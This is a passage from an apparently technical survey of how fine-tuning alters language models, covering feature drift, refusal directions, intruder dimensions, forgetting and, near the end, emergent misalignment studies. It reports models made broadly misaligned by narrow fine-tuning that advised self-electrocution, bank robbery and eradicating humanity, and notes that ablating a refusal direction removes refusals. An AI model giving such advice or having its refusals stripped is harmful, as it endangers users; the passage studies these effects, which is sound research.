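Jain and colleagues repeated the retraining test on models that write simple children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. In one of these models, the share of stories with a twist rose from 12% to 56% in 30 steps, compared with a rise from 12% to 31% in a control model that had not previously been trained on twists. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from about 16 stories, which would make the final counts 9 and 5. The loss curves are better evidence,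 because the fine-tuned models' loss fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

How thin the wrapper is depends on how the model is fine-tuned. The results with 5 to 15 neurons come from fine-tuning at a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate. At a tenth of the pretraining rate, the probes sometimes recovered less of the old ability. In another model, whose attention patterns are easy to read, this higher rate changed which letters the model attended to, as long as the data offered no shortcut.

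Switching off any LoRA adapter restores the base model exactly, so the ease of removing a private adapter does not test the wrapper account. A better test would be to remove the adapter's rank-1 components one at a time and see whether a few of them produce most of its effect.

### Old features in new places

*Feature Drift* similarly argues that fine-tuning mostly changes when and how strongly existing SAE features activate, and creates few new ones. The study covers six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and their chat versions, with SAEs trained on the base models. Switching from web text to chat text increased the variance the SAEs failed to explain by about 5%, while switching from the base model to the chat model added only 2–3%.

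The SAEs might transfer well only because the hidden states had barely changed. To rule this out, the study separately examines tokens where the two models' hidden states had a cosine below 0.9, which is a relative drift of over 45% if their lengths are equal. These made up 13–17% of tokens, depending on the layer. Each SAE activates 100 features per token, and judging by the overlap figures, the two models shared only about 18 to 67 of them.

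On these tokens, the SAE's squared reconstruction error was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two models' hidden states. *Feature Drift* treats any ratio below 1 as a sign that the base dictionary captures the chat model's own patterns. But with an error this large, the hidden states could still differ substantially along directions that the dictionary doesn't contain.

The causal test concerns refusals. Arditi and colleagues had earlier found that a single direction in a chat model's hidden states controls whether the model refuses a request. Researchers compute this direction by subtracting the average hidden state on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. Removing the direction stops the refusals, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

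In Gemma-2-2B, the researchers selected the 64 features whose activation increased most from harmless to harmful requests in the chat model. They then found the weighted sum of these features that came closest to the refusal direction. For comparison, they did the same with the 64 features that activated most selectively on harmful requests in the base model. Only 5 features were in both sets.

They tested both directions in the chat model on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. Removing the direction built from the chat model's features reduced safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, and adding it made the model refuse about half of the harmless requests. Removing the true direction also reduced safe responses to about 10%. Removing the direction built from the base model's features still left about 70% of responses safe, and adding it made the model refuse less than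 5% of the harmless requests.

Features that existed before chat training can therefore control refusals, but they may not be the whole mechanism. The direction built from the chat model's features has a cosine of 0.51 with the true direction, so it misses about three quarters of the true direction's squared length. The missing part may consist of other existing features or of new directions. This test can't distinguish between these possibilities because it builds everything from the old dictionary.

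It is also odd that removing such a rough copy of the refusal direction works as well as removing the original. If a hidden state points along the true direction, removing a copy that has a cosine of 0.51 with it takes away only about a quarter of that component. Perhaps a small reduction is enough to make refusals drop sharply, particularly when the researchers repeat it at every layer. Or perhaps the 64 features carry information about refusal that the average difference misses. A useful control would be to pick 64 features from the whole dictionary by how well they fit the refusal direction, regardless of when they activate. If those worked equally well, the test would provide little evidence about feature drift.

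### The layers that change and the layers that matter

Patching every connection separately takes a very long time because a model has thousands of them. To find important connections, Li and colleagues used edge attribution patching, a gradient method that estimates the effects of all the patches at once. It treats the model as a network of components, such as attention heads and feed-forward networks. An edge runs from one component to another if the first component's output forms part of the second's input.

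The method needs a corrupted copy of each input, such as "a sometimes tedious film" with "tedious" masked. For each edge, let a be the receiving component's input on the normal text, and a′ the same input when the sending component's part comes from the corrupted text. The edge's score is the size of

∇L · (a − a′)

Here L is the correct answer's logit minus the highest wrong answer's logit, and ∇L is its gradient with respect to the receiving component's input. The formula is a linear approximation, like g · e for the loss, and it can be inaccurate when the patch is large.

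Li and colleagues applied this method to their four fine-tuned models (GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B), using two datasets each for sentiment, question answering and translation. Keeping only the 400 highest-scoring edges preserved at least 90% of task performance. When they checked the scores with real patches, corrupting those 400 edges reduced performance by 79–86%, compared with 44–67% for 400 random edges. The top-scoring edges are therefore more important than random ones, although corrupting random edges was also very damaging.

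Li and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each head's attention patterns before and after fine-tuning to see where the model had changed. They describe a layer's amount of change and its edge scores as largely uncorrelated, or only weakly correlated, but give no correlation coefficient. They do report an entropy for each curve, which measures how evenly its values are spread across layers. The edge scores are concentrated in fewer layers than the attention change is. But shuffling the layers would leave the entropy the same, so it cannot show whether the two curves peak in the same layers, and the evidence that they don't match comes from the plotted curves.

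The mismatch also depends on the measure of change. The largest changes measured by CKA were always in about the last tenth of the layers. A more direct test would be to patch base-model activations into the tuned model, layer by layer, and see which patches restore the base model's behaviour.

Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model on one task usually made it worse at a different kind of task, and the loss tended to be larger when the two tasks shared more of their top edges. They then froze the shared components and trained only the rest. In all nine combinations they tested, the model did better on the other task than after ordinary fine-tuning, by between 2% and 84%. Some of the benefit may come from training fewer weights, which could be tested by freezing an equal number of other components. If the result holds up, the side effects of a user's adapter will depend on which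 components it alters as well as on the total drift.

### Scaling what fine-tuning added

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, split the whole computation into a pretrained part and a fine-tuning part. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to the hidden state it receives. Let f be what the base model's layer adds and f′ what the tuned model's layer adds. If x is the tuned model's hidden state entering the layer, the state leaving it is

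x + f(x) + [f′(x) − f(x)]

The term in brackets is the fine-tuning component. The split is exact for any fine-tuned model of this design and takes about as much computation as running a model twice.

One way to test whether the fine-tuning component changes the output is to multiply it by a factor α at every layer. An α of 0 gives the base model, and an α of 1 gives the tuned one. Nuti and colleagues varied α between 0.75 and 1.25 in nine chat models, using 23 sets of yes-or-no questions about personality and political or religious views. When they chose α to raise agreement with the statements, agreement on held-out questions rose by an average of 1.6 to 5.2 points, depending on the model. When they chose it to lower agreement, agreement fell by 2.8 to 25.2 points. Changing the strength of the fine-tuning component therefore changes the output, but scaling every layer at once doesn't show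 which layers are responsible.

TuCo, short for Tuning Contribution, is a score for a single prompt. Add up the fine-tuning components of all layers at the last token to get T, and the pretrained contributions f(x) to get P. Then

TuCo = ‖T‖ / (‖P‖ + ‖T‖)

where the bars here mean the sum of the absolute values. Nuti and colleagues use it instead of comparing final hidden states because fine-tuning can alter the intermediate states without affecting the next token.

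They give an example with two layers, a starting state of 0 and a vector h. In the base model, the state is h after the first layer and 2h after the second. In the tuned model, the first layer adds 2h and the second adds nothing, so the state is 2h after both. The final states are identical, but after the first layer the tuned model's state is twice as long as the base model's, a relative drift of 100%. For the tuned model's second layer, the pretrained part is 2h, because the base layer would have doubled its input, and the fine-tuning part is −2h. Summed over both layers, the pretrained part is P = 3h and the fine-tuning part is T = −h, which gives a TuCo of 1/4.

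With a small change to the example, TuCo is 0 even though the drift halfway through is still 100%. Suppose the base model's second layer adds h whatever its input. The hidden states in both models are the same as before, but the fine-tuning parts are now h and −h, which cancel.

TuCo also counts some effects of training as pretrained. If training changes only the first layer, every later layer receives an altered input, but TuCo counts the later layers' responses in P, the pretrained part. In Wu's terms, TuCo's fine-tuning part includes the drift that each layer creates but not the drift carried over from earlier layers. The fine-tuning part can therefore be small even when a change near the input has large effects in later layers.

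Nuti and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B prompts that listed questions with the answer "No" and then asked whether it would rain. As the lists grew longer, the chat model's final hidden state moved closer to the base model's, but TuCo at first increased. They interpret this as growing internal activity from fine-tuning while the output stays the same. A similar final state doesn't mean that the two models computed it in the same way. However, Nuti and colleagues report this comparison for only one model and one type of prompt.

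Nuti and colleagues also prove that the final states must be close if the fine-tuning part stays small relative to the pretrained part through all the layers. The guarantee is too loose to use in practice because it contains the factor (1 + s)ᴸ, where L is the number of layers and s is how strongly a change in a base layer's input can affect that layer's contribution. With 32 layers and s equal to 1, the factor is over 4 billion.

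### Rerouting or new structure

These experiments mostly suggest that fine-tuning changes how the model uses mechanisms it already has. The original circuit still works in the tuned models, deleting a few neurons restores a lost skill, and original features can control refusals. Li and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues, who tracked circuits through fine-tuning on mathematics and found that it mainly reorganised the connections between components. *Feature Drift* cites several studies in which the directions behind a new behaviour, including some personality traits, already existed in the base model.

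Other studies find new features, such as ones for tool use and apologies in chat models. The choice of method partly explains the disagreement, since dictionaries trained on the base model miss new features and crosscoders sometimes falsely identify features as new. Intervening on a feature, as in Blackwell's ablation of the Alpaca adapter, shows that it affects the output but doesn't establish that fine-tuning created it.

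The two views are also hard to separate in borderline cases. The extra heads in Goat-7B existed before fine-tuning, but they were not part of the circuit found in the base model. Similarly, a new combination of 64 old features is still a new direction in the hidden state. The practical question is whether a dictionary or circuit from the base model is enough to predict what the tuned model will do, and the evidence is mixed. The original 72 heads explain less than half of the gain from arithmetic training, and the 64 features recover only about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length.

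One user's history is usually much smaller than the datasets used to train chat models, so the model has less data from which to learn anything new. The learning-rate results also suggest that training with a low learning rate leaves existing abilities in place. An adapter trained for one user is therefore more likely to reroute existing abilities than to build new ones, but none of these five studies intervened on such an adapter.

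## Varying the amount and the method of training

One user's history contains little data, but a developer still chooses the number of training steps, the learning rate, the adapter rank and the training method. Several experiments vary these choices while keeping the training data or the task the same. Some measure the shape of a cloud of hidden states, while others look for unusual directions in the weights or test the loss on old text. Because the measurements differ, their figures can be compared only within each study.

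### The first steps of a run

*Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) followed four models through LoRA training: TinyLlama-1.1B, Gemma-3-1B, Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion weights) and Mistral-7B. Phi-3-mini could already follow instructions, while the other three had only been pretrained. The training texts were answers that human raters had preferred for being helpful, harmless or a mix of the two. All adapters had rank 8 and acted on the attention matrices.

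Persistent homology describes the shape of a cloud of points. Here, each cloud has 250 points, and each point is the hidden state at the last token of one prompt. The method links any two points that are closer than some distance, then gradually increases that distance. Separate clusters merge, and some chains of links close into loops, which fill in later. For four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1, a loop appears at a distance of 1, when the sides link up, and disappears at 1.41, when the diagonals do. The cloud's barcode lists the distances at which each cluster and loop appears and disappears.

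Malhotra and colleagues compared the barcodes of successive checkpoints to see how fast the shape was changing. A barcode depends only on the distances between points, so, like CKA, it is unaffected by rotating the whole cloud or shifting every point by the same amount. Unlike CKA, it changes when the overall scale changes.

Checkpoints were saved every 5 steps early in training. The loops changed fastest around steps 15 to 20 in Gemma and steps 5 to 10 in Phi-3-mini and Mistral, then more slowly. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training set, significantly more of the movement occurred in the first third of the checkpoints than when their order was randomly shuffled. Three of the models gave nearly the same curves when rerun with other random seeds. Simpler measures, such as the movement of the cloud's centre, also peaked early, so the early peak does not depend on the topological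 method.

Each step used 32 examples, so the peaks came after roughly 160 to 640 examples, which is within the range of average history lengths in Tan and colleagues' benchmark. With a similar batch size and learning rate, a single pass through one user's history would, for many users, end before the peak or soon after it.

The peak may occur because LoRA's correction starts at zero and takes a few steps to grow, while the gradients usually shrink once the model has learned the general form of the answers. But LoRA's slow start can't be the full explanation, because *Optimizing Soft Prompt Tuning via Structural Evolution* (2026) reports a similar short-lived peak in the average lifetime of loops during soft-prompt tuning, which trains a few vectors placed before the text and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

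The loops also kept changing after about step 35, when the simpler measures had returned to their floor. Malhotra and colleagues interpret this as continuing reorganisation that the simpler measures miss, but it could also be noise. Averaging over 250 points removes most random jitter from the cloud's centre, but jitter in individual points still changes the barcode. Because the distance between two barcodes is never negative, these small changes add up instead of cancelling.

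Another of their measures, the entropy of the cluster bars, describes how evenly the bars' lengths are distributed. It fell during training in the three pretrained models and rose in Phi-3-mini. But they found that a cloud of random points has an entropy of about 5.07, close to the values in the trained models. This is also the maximum for their 160-point samples, because each sample has 159 finite cluster bars and the natural logarithm of 159 is about 5.07. We can therefore infer little about structure from the entropy alone. Phi-3-mini was also the only instruction-tuned model in the study, so the contrast could have causes other than instruction tuning.

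### Refusals and next-token probabilities

To see whether the internal change affected behaviour, Malhotra and colleagues measured how often the models refused harmful requests. In the three pretrained models, the refusal rate stayed at 2–3% throughout training, which they call the noise floor. In Phi-3-mini it reached 8–40%, depending on the training set. They conclude that a pretrained model's internal representations can reorganise substantially without a corresponding change in coarse measures of behaviour.

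The refusal test used only 60 prompts, so 2–3% means one or two refusals. One refusal in 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%, so the test could have missed a modest change.

Malhotra and colleagues did detect a change in output with a finer measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL divergence) between the next-token probabilities of successive checkpoints. In nine tabulated runs on Gemma, Phi-3-mini and Mistral, the output changed fastest at the same checkpoint as the topology in four runs and one checkpoint later in five. Checkpoints were five steps apart, so the internal change came at most slightly before the change in next-token probabilities. Only the refusal rate seemed to stay the same.

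Training can keep affecting the model beyond 20 steps, despite the early peak. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that forgetting tends to worsen with longer training. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024, presented at NeurIPS 2025), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base for up to five passes through a large dataset. Its loss on pretraining text kept rising even after its accuracy on the new task had stopped improving. A developer who keeps training on the same user's text may therefore get more side effects without further benefit.

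### Learning rate and LoRA's reputation for forgetting less

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* is the source of the common belief that LoRA adapters cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning. It compared the two methods on Llama-2-7B, using code and mathematics as training data, and measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After training on code instructions, the fully tuned model scored 0.414 and the rank-64 LoRA model 0.509. After training on mathematics instructions, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.559 for full fine-tuning and 0.567 for LoRA at rank 256.

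LoRA might forget less only because it learns less. Shuttleworth and colleagues tested this by comparing RoBERTa models that had reached about the same accuracy on six classification tasks, and LoRA still forgot less. But when they varied the learning rate on one of these tasks, the LoRA models trained at high rates forgot more than the fully tuned model. All of these LoRA runs ended with similar accuracy on the new task, so that accuracy could not be used to tell which models had forgotten more.

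*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) challenges the original comparison more directly. The 2024 study compared the methods at the learning rate where each learned the new task best, but full fine-tuning at a lower rate also learns less and forgets less. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* reproduced the 2024 result when it used only the best rate for each method. When it compared all the rates, with full fine-tuning using the same optimizer as pretraining, some fully tuned checkpoint always beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting. This comparison across rates includes GPT-2, a much smaller model than those in most personalization studies.

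LoRA also keeps its advantage in image classification. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained CLIP, an image-and-text model, to classify satellite photographs. Full fine-tuning reached 97.2% accuracy but retained 41.2% of the model's original accuracy on a general image test, while LoRA reached 95.2% and retained 86.4%. Retention under full fine-tuning fell from 55.0% at the lowest of four learning rates to 3.7% at the highest, so lowering the rate within this range did not close the gap with LoRA.

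In the same experiment, the spread of attention changed by almost the same amount in those two models (0.99% and 0.98%), but one retained twice as much of its old accuracy as the other. The change in attention spread therefore did not indicate how much each model forgot, though attention spread is only one property of a model's computation.

Learning rate also matters when choosing between types of adapter. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compared LoRA with several related methods in 12 settings across language and image models. LoRA had the lowest average forgetting in 9 of them. In one of the other three, which used a small-capacity adapter on a Qwen model, LoRA had the most forgetting because the selection procedure had picked an unusually high learning rate for it.

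A developer can also limit forgetting by penalising changes to the weights. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) penalised changes more heavily for weights that matter more for the old tasks. This reduced forgetting by about 4 percentage points compared with ordinary LoRA, but stronger penalties made the model learn the new task more slowly or less well.

### Intruder dimensions

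Shuttleworth and colleagues attribute LoRA's forgetting to how it changes the weights. They split each weight matrix, before and after training, into pieces that each have a reading direction, a scale and an output direction. For the ten pieces with the largest scales in the trained matrix, they compared each output direction with every output direction in the original. They counted a piece as an intruder dimension if its highest cosine similarity was below a threshold, such as 0.5.

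An intruder dimension is a new mixture of the original directions. Although those directions span the whole space, a mixture of many of them can differ greatly from each one. In two dimensions, any direction has a cosine of at least 0.71 with one of the two axes, but in 4,096 dimensions, a direction that mixes all the axes equally has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

RoBERTa models trained with LoRA had intruder dimensions at ranks up to 16, and Llama-2-7B models trained with LoRA had them at ranks up to 256. Fully fine-tuned models had almost none. LoRA has to fit its whole change to a weight matrix into a few components, so each can become large enough to rank among the strongest in the matrix. Full fine-tuning can spread a change of similar size over hundreds of components, none of which stands out.

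Intruder dimensions are counted in the weights, but their effect on a hidden state depends on the input, so the count can't be converted into a relative drift.

*VeFA* (2025) objects that the cosine test gives different results for networks that compute the same thing with their neurons in a different order. That would matter for two networks trained separately, but much less for a model and its own fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning does not reorder the neurons.

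### Rank, data and the number of intruders

Higher-rank adapters had fewer intruders, and a Llama-2-7B adapter of rank 2048 had none. But in the RoBERTa experiments, the learning rate fell as rank rose. Shuttleworth and colleagues set LoRA's scaling constant to twice the rank and kept the product of that constant and the learning rate fixed, so the rank-64 adapters trained at a learning rate 64 times lower than the rank-1 adapters. Since a lower learning rate also reduces the number of intruders, these runs don't show how much of the reduction is due to rank.

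With the scaling constant instead fixed at 8 for all ranks, even high-rank adapters had intruder dimensions and caused more forgetting, though accuracy on the new task was similar. Rank alone therefore doesn't determine how many intruder dimensions an adapter has.

At rank 8, training on more of the dataset produced more intruders until the number levelled off, while at rank 1 the number was about the same for every amount of data. The training recipe was the same throughout, so larger datasets probably also meant more training steps. This suggests that a short user history would produce fewer intruders at rank 8, but it is unclear whether that would be because there are fewer different examples or fewer steps.

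Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, give a more general account of the dose. For each layer, they use the spectrum of scales in the original weight matrix to calculate a threshold, the strength above which a piece of the update creates an intruder. In tests on 18 adapters for several kinds of model, the calculated threshold was within a factor of two of the observed one in 82% of layers. It also predicted where the model would begin to get worse at predicting ordinary text.

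If this holds for users' adapters, side effects would begin once some layers crossed their thresholds, rather than increase smoothly with the amount of training. A developer could use the weights alone to check whether any layer had crossed its threshold, without reading anything the user wrote.

### Do intruders cause the forgetting?

When RoBERTa was fine-tuned with different training lengths and learning rates, the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting, but no significant correlation with accuracy on the new task. In Llama-2-7B, the correlation with forgetting was 0.59. Longer training and higher learning rates increase both intruder dimensions and forgetting, so the two would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

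Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore scaled down the strongest intruder in each weight matrix and left everything else unchanged. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on mathematics. Forgetting is the increase in loss on pretraining text that fine-tuning caused, and all entries are percentage changes from the unaltered fine-tuned model.

| Intruder strength kept | Accuracy, rank 16 | Forgetting, rank 16 | Accuracy, rank 256 | Forgetting, rank 256 |
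|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.0 | −10.5 | −0.8 | −5.2 |
| 70% | −2.7 | −28.2 | +0.5 | −15.5 |
| 50% | −6.6 | −40.4 | +1.8 | −25.2 |
| 30% | −15.0 | −46.5 | −0.1 | −33.3 |

At rank 256, a third of the forgetting disappeared with almost no loss of accuracy. At rank 16, which is much closer to the rank of a typical private adapter, the intruder dimensions were partly useful, and halving them removed 40% of the forgetting but also 6.6% of the accuracy. Shuttleworth and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minimal, which fits small reductions in the intruder dimensions better than large ones.

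For comparison, they shrank a neighbouring piece that came from the original matrix, and forgetting got worse. This is a weak control because shrinking an intruder mostly undoes training and brings the matrix closer to the base model, while shrinking an original piece takes it further away. A better control would remove an equally large part of the update that does not belong to an intruder.

Xie and Alanwar come closer to this by comparing interventions of equal size. They report that the layers above their thresholds account for the forgetting, and that the size of the update does not explain it. Using the thresholds to limit the strength of pieces of the update reduced forgetting by 62% in the model most prone to it, without hurting performance on the new task. These results support a causal role for intruders, or at least for the layers that contain them.

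Intruder dimensions may accumulate when a developer merges one adapter after another into the weights. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning in this setting. However, *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that LoRA caused far less forgetting than full fine-tuning when BERT was trained on successive tasks.

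### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

*RL's Razor* compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model's own answers when they are correct. Both methods started from Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct and used the same prompts, which covered mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. Dozens of runs with different settings allowed comparisons between models that had learned the new task equally well. RL left scores on unrelated benchmarks almost unchanged, while SFT lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics. SFT runs on chemistry with models of 7 and 14 billion weights showed the same trade-off between learning the new task and keeping scores on unrelated benchmarks.

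The paper then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under both methods. The experiment used a small network that sorted images of handwritten digits into even and odd, with any even digit accepted as the answer for an even one. Forgetting was measured as the loss of accuracy on pictures of clothing, which the network had learned to classify earlier. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the base and tuned networks on the new task, with the base network's probabilities as the first argument. A curve fitted to it accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting.

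Changes in hidden activations accounted for only 52–55% of the variation in forgetting, and changes in weights for 34–58%. Forgetting differed between training methods even when activations changed by the same amount. So in this small network, an output measure predicted forgetting much better than the internal distances, which weight every direction equally. KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in the language models, but the paper compares it with the other measures only in the small network.

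*RL's Razor* measured hidden states in language models for another purpose. It used random Wikipedia paragraphs to compare the base model with an SFT model and an RL model that had similar accuracy on the new task. Similarity to the base model was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT, measured with a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both models. Here SFT changed both the internals and the outputs more than RL did, even on text unrelated to the training. The variant can fall faster than ordinary CKA, so 0.56 is not comparable with the CKA values from other studies.

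### Why the model's own answers keep it closer to the base

Suppose a question has two acceptable answers. The base model gives the first a probability of 0.3, the second 0.1, and wrong answers the remaining 0.6. RL rewards both acceptable answers, so it can remove the wrong ones and keep the ratio between the acceptable ones, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. Both probabilities are 2.5 times their old values, so the KL divergence, KL(tuned ‖ base), is log 2.5, or 0.92. If every SFT example contains the second answer, the model learns to give it a probability of 1, and the divergence is log 10, or 2.30. Both tuned models always answer acceptably, but the SFT model has moved much further from the base model.

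*RL's Razor* proves that, under idealised conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the correct solution closest to the base model in this sense. The paper acknowledges that real neural networks don't meet all of those conditions. It also tested the explanation on the digit task, using SFT answers chosen to keep the network as close as possible to the base. SFT on these answers caused even less forgetting than RL. In another test, SFT on text from an RL-trained model matched RL's own trade-off between learning and forgetting. The difference therefore comes largely from the answers the model trains on, not from the training formula.

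The results in *RL's Razor* contradict an earlier explanation by Lai and colleagues, who attribute RL's advantage to learning from wrong answers. On the chemistry questions, RL that learned only from correct answers behaved like ordinary RL, while a method that learned from wrong answers but took its examples from outside sources behaved like SFT. Mukherjee and colleagues had proposed that RL changes only a small share of the weights. *RL's Razor* attributes this to the commonly used number format, which rounds away very small changes. With a more precise format, the updates were no longer sparse and performance was the same.

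Per-user adapters usually train on the user's own writing, which is outside text in this sense. The base model may assign much of it a low probability, and the training is meant to raise that probability. A developer therefore can't minimise KL divergence on that text without losing the personal style. These experiments used tasks with correct answers, so they don't show how much forgetting a change of style would cause.

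### Similar hidden-state shifts with opposite results

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared how SFT and RL changed hidden states and outputs in a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained three versions on about 47,000 mathematics problems. Two used SFT on correct solutions from an even larger model, one with long reasoning traces and one without. The third used RL on the same problems with only the final answers.

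The measure of internal shift uses the two directions along which the hidden states vary most. It averages the positions of a set of inputs along these directions, averages the result over all layers, and takes the distance between the base and tuned models. The table compares this shift with average test scores, in percent. "General" covers tests of skills such as conversation, instruction following and common sense.

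| Model | Shift, mathematics | Shift, general | Score, mathematics | Score, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 | 27.7 | 45.7 |
| SFT, reasoning traces | 19.2 | 38.2 | 49.8 | 21.1 |
| SFT, no traces | 21.4 | 113.7 | 32.3 | 29.0 |
| RL | 8.5 | 36.9 | 53.8 | 53.2 |

Huan and colleagues conclude that RL causes the smallest shift, which is true in every column. But on general inputs, the RL model moved almost as far as the SFT model with reasoning traces, and RL improved on the base model's score while SFT with traces lost more than half of it. The SFT model without traces moved three times as far as the one with traces but scored higher. The size of this shift therefore does not predict whether general performance improves or worsens.

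This may be partly because the measure is crude. It covers two directions out of thousands and tracks only the average position of the inputs, so it misses changes that move individual inputs in opposite directions. The distances are also absolute, so layers with large hidden states can dominate them.

Output measures separated RL from SFT more clearly. On an instruction-following test, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.019 for RL and 0.283 for SFT without traces. On mathematics problems, the figures were 0.084 and 0.372. Huan and colleagues also had each tuned model write an answer and checked how highly the base model ranked each token. The average shift in rank was 0.98 for RL and 10.6 for SFT without traces. They don't give these averages for the model tuned by SFT with traces, whose hidden states had moved about as far as the RL model's.

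Some of the loss in general performance may come from the form of the model's answers rather than a loss of ability. After SFT with reasoning traces, accuracy on a test of detecting made-up facts fell from 35.7% to 2.3%. Guessing should get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so the model was probably not answering in the form the test required. Huan and colleagues give an example that fits this explanation. When asked to write a resignation email, an SFT model produced a string of reasoning words such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Alternatively".

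## Varying the content of the training data

To test whether content matters more than quantity, researchers keep the training method and the number of examples the same and change only the answers. Most of these experiments use narrow fine-tuning, in which every example shares a subject, a format or a purpose. One user's history is also narrow, since it has one author and a few recurring subjects, but usually less uniform than these datasets.

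### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that advised users to electrocute themselves and called for the eradication of humanity.

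Comparison models were trained either on secure code or on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that matched controls like these avoid the effect. The educational control suggests that insecure code causes the effect mainly when the assistant gives it to a user who doesn't expect it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, but training it on the correct answers did not. For example, after training on wrong car advice, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly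 rob a bank. The subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than the obviously wrong ones.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured how often training on harmful advice leads to misaligned answers in four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They trained LoRA adapters on 5,400 examples of medical, legal or security advice that was either sound or subtly harmful. Another language model judged the answers to eight open-ended questions. Harmful advice led to misaligned answers in 17–35% of cases, and sound advice in 0–0.4%, or at most one answer in 240. The settings and the number of examples were the same for both kinds of advice, so the difference comes from the content of the advice.

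### Replications and limits

The effect varies greatly between models. Domingues and colleagues trained 104 adapters, one for each combination of eight open models and 13 datasets. They tested eight behaviours separately, such as deception and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), and left out test items on the subject of the training data. Their score is the rise in a bad behaviour as a share of the room left for it to rise:

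(new rate − old rate) / (1 − old rate)

A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 therefore scores 0.4. The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and the matched harmless datasets scored near zero. Ministral also lost nearly 7 points on tests of ability, so some of its score may reflect lost ability. The adapters acted on attention in only 16 of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers, which may explain why almost nothing changed in that model.

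Fine-tuning on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across all eight models on the eight questions that most studies use. The same adapters scored 0.18 on discrimination, a change in the output that the usual questions did not detect. Domingues and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the rate in Vetter and colleagues' experiments, and one run per combination. The low learning rate may explain some of the weak effects.

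The training method also affects how broadly the same training data changes a model's behavior. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that, in a model with 32 billion weights, raising the LoRA rank from 1 to 64 reduced broad misalignment almost to zero but strengthened the tendency to write insecure code. The paper attributes this to the larger adapter having enough capacity to learn the narrow skill precisely.

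The task in the training examples matters more than the topic. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) crossed three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). Each LoRA adapter was trained on harmful answers from one of the twelve combinations and tested on all twelve. Misalignment spread more strongly to other topics within the same task than to other tasks within the same topic. The study only traced harmful behaviour, but if harmless habits spread in the same way, an adapter trained on someone's emails would change emails on new subjects more than it would change summaries of familiar ones.

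Superficial properties of the data can also produce misleading results. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, which then stayed aligned through another round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice could misalign the model again. Wang and colleagues had found that 200 harmless examples reversed the effect of insecure code, and Askin and colleagues had found that aligned data from almost any combination did so. Rao and colleagues' result is a reason to check answer lengths in such experiments, though it does not show that length explains the earlier findings.

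Rao and colleagues also found that sudden turns in the direction of the LoRA weights did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) objects that comparing successive adapter checkpoints in this way gives only correlational evidence.

### Trait directions in the hidden states

Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, directions in hidden-state space that represent character traits such as evil or sycophancy. Researchers compute each one like the refusal direction, but from prompts that elicit the trait and prompts that elicit its opposite. If d is this direction, scaled to length 1, and e is the drift from fine-tuning, the movement along the trait is e · d. For example, a drift of length 10 that has a cosine of 0.3 with d moves the model by 3 along the trait.

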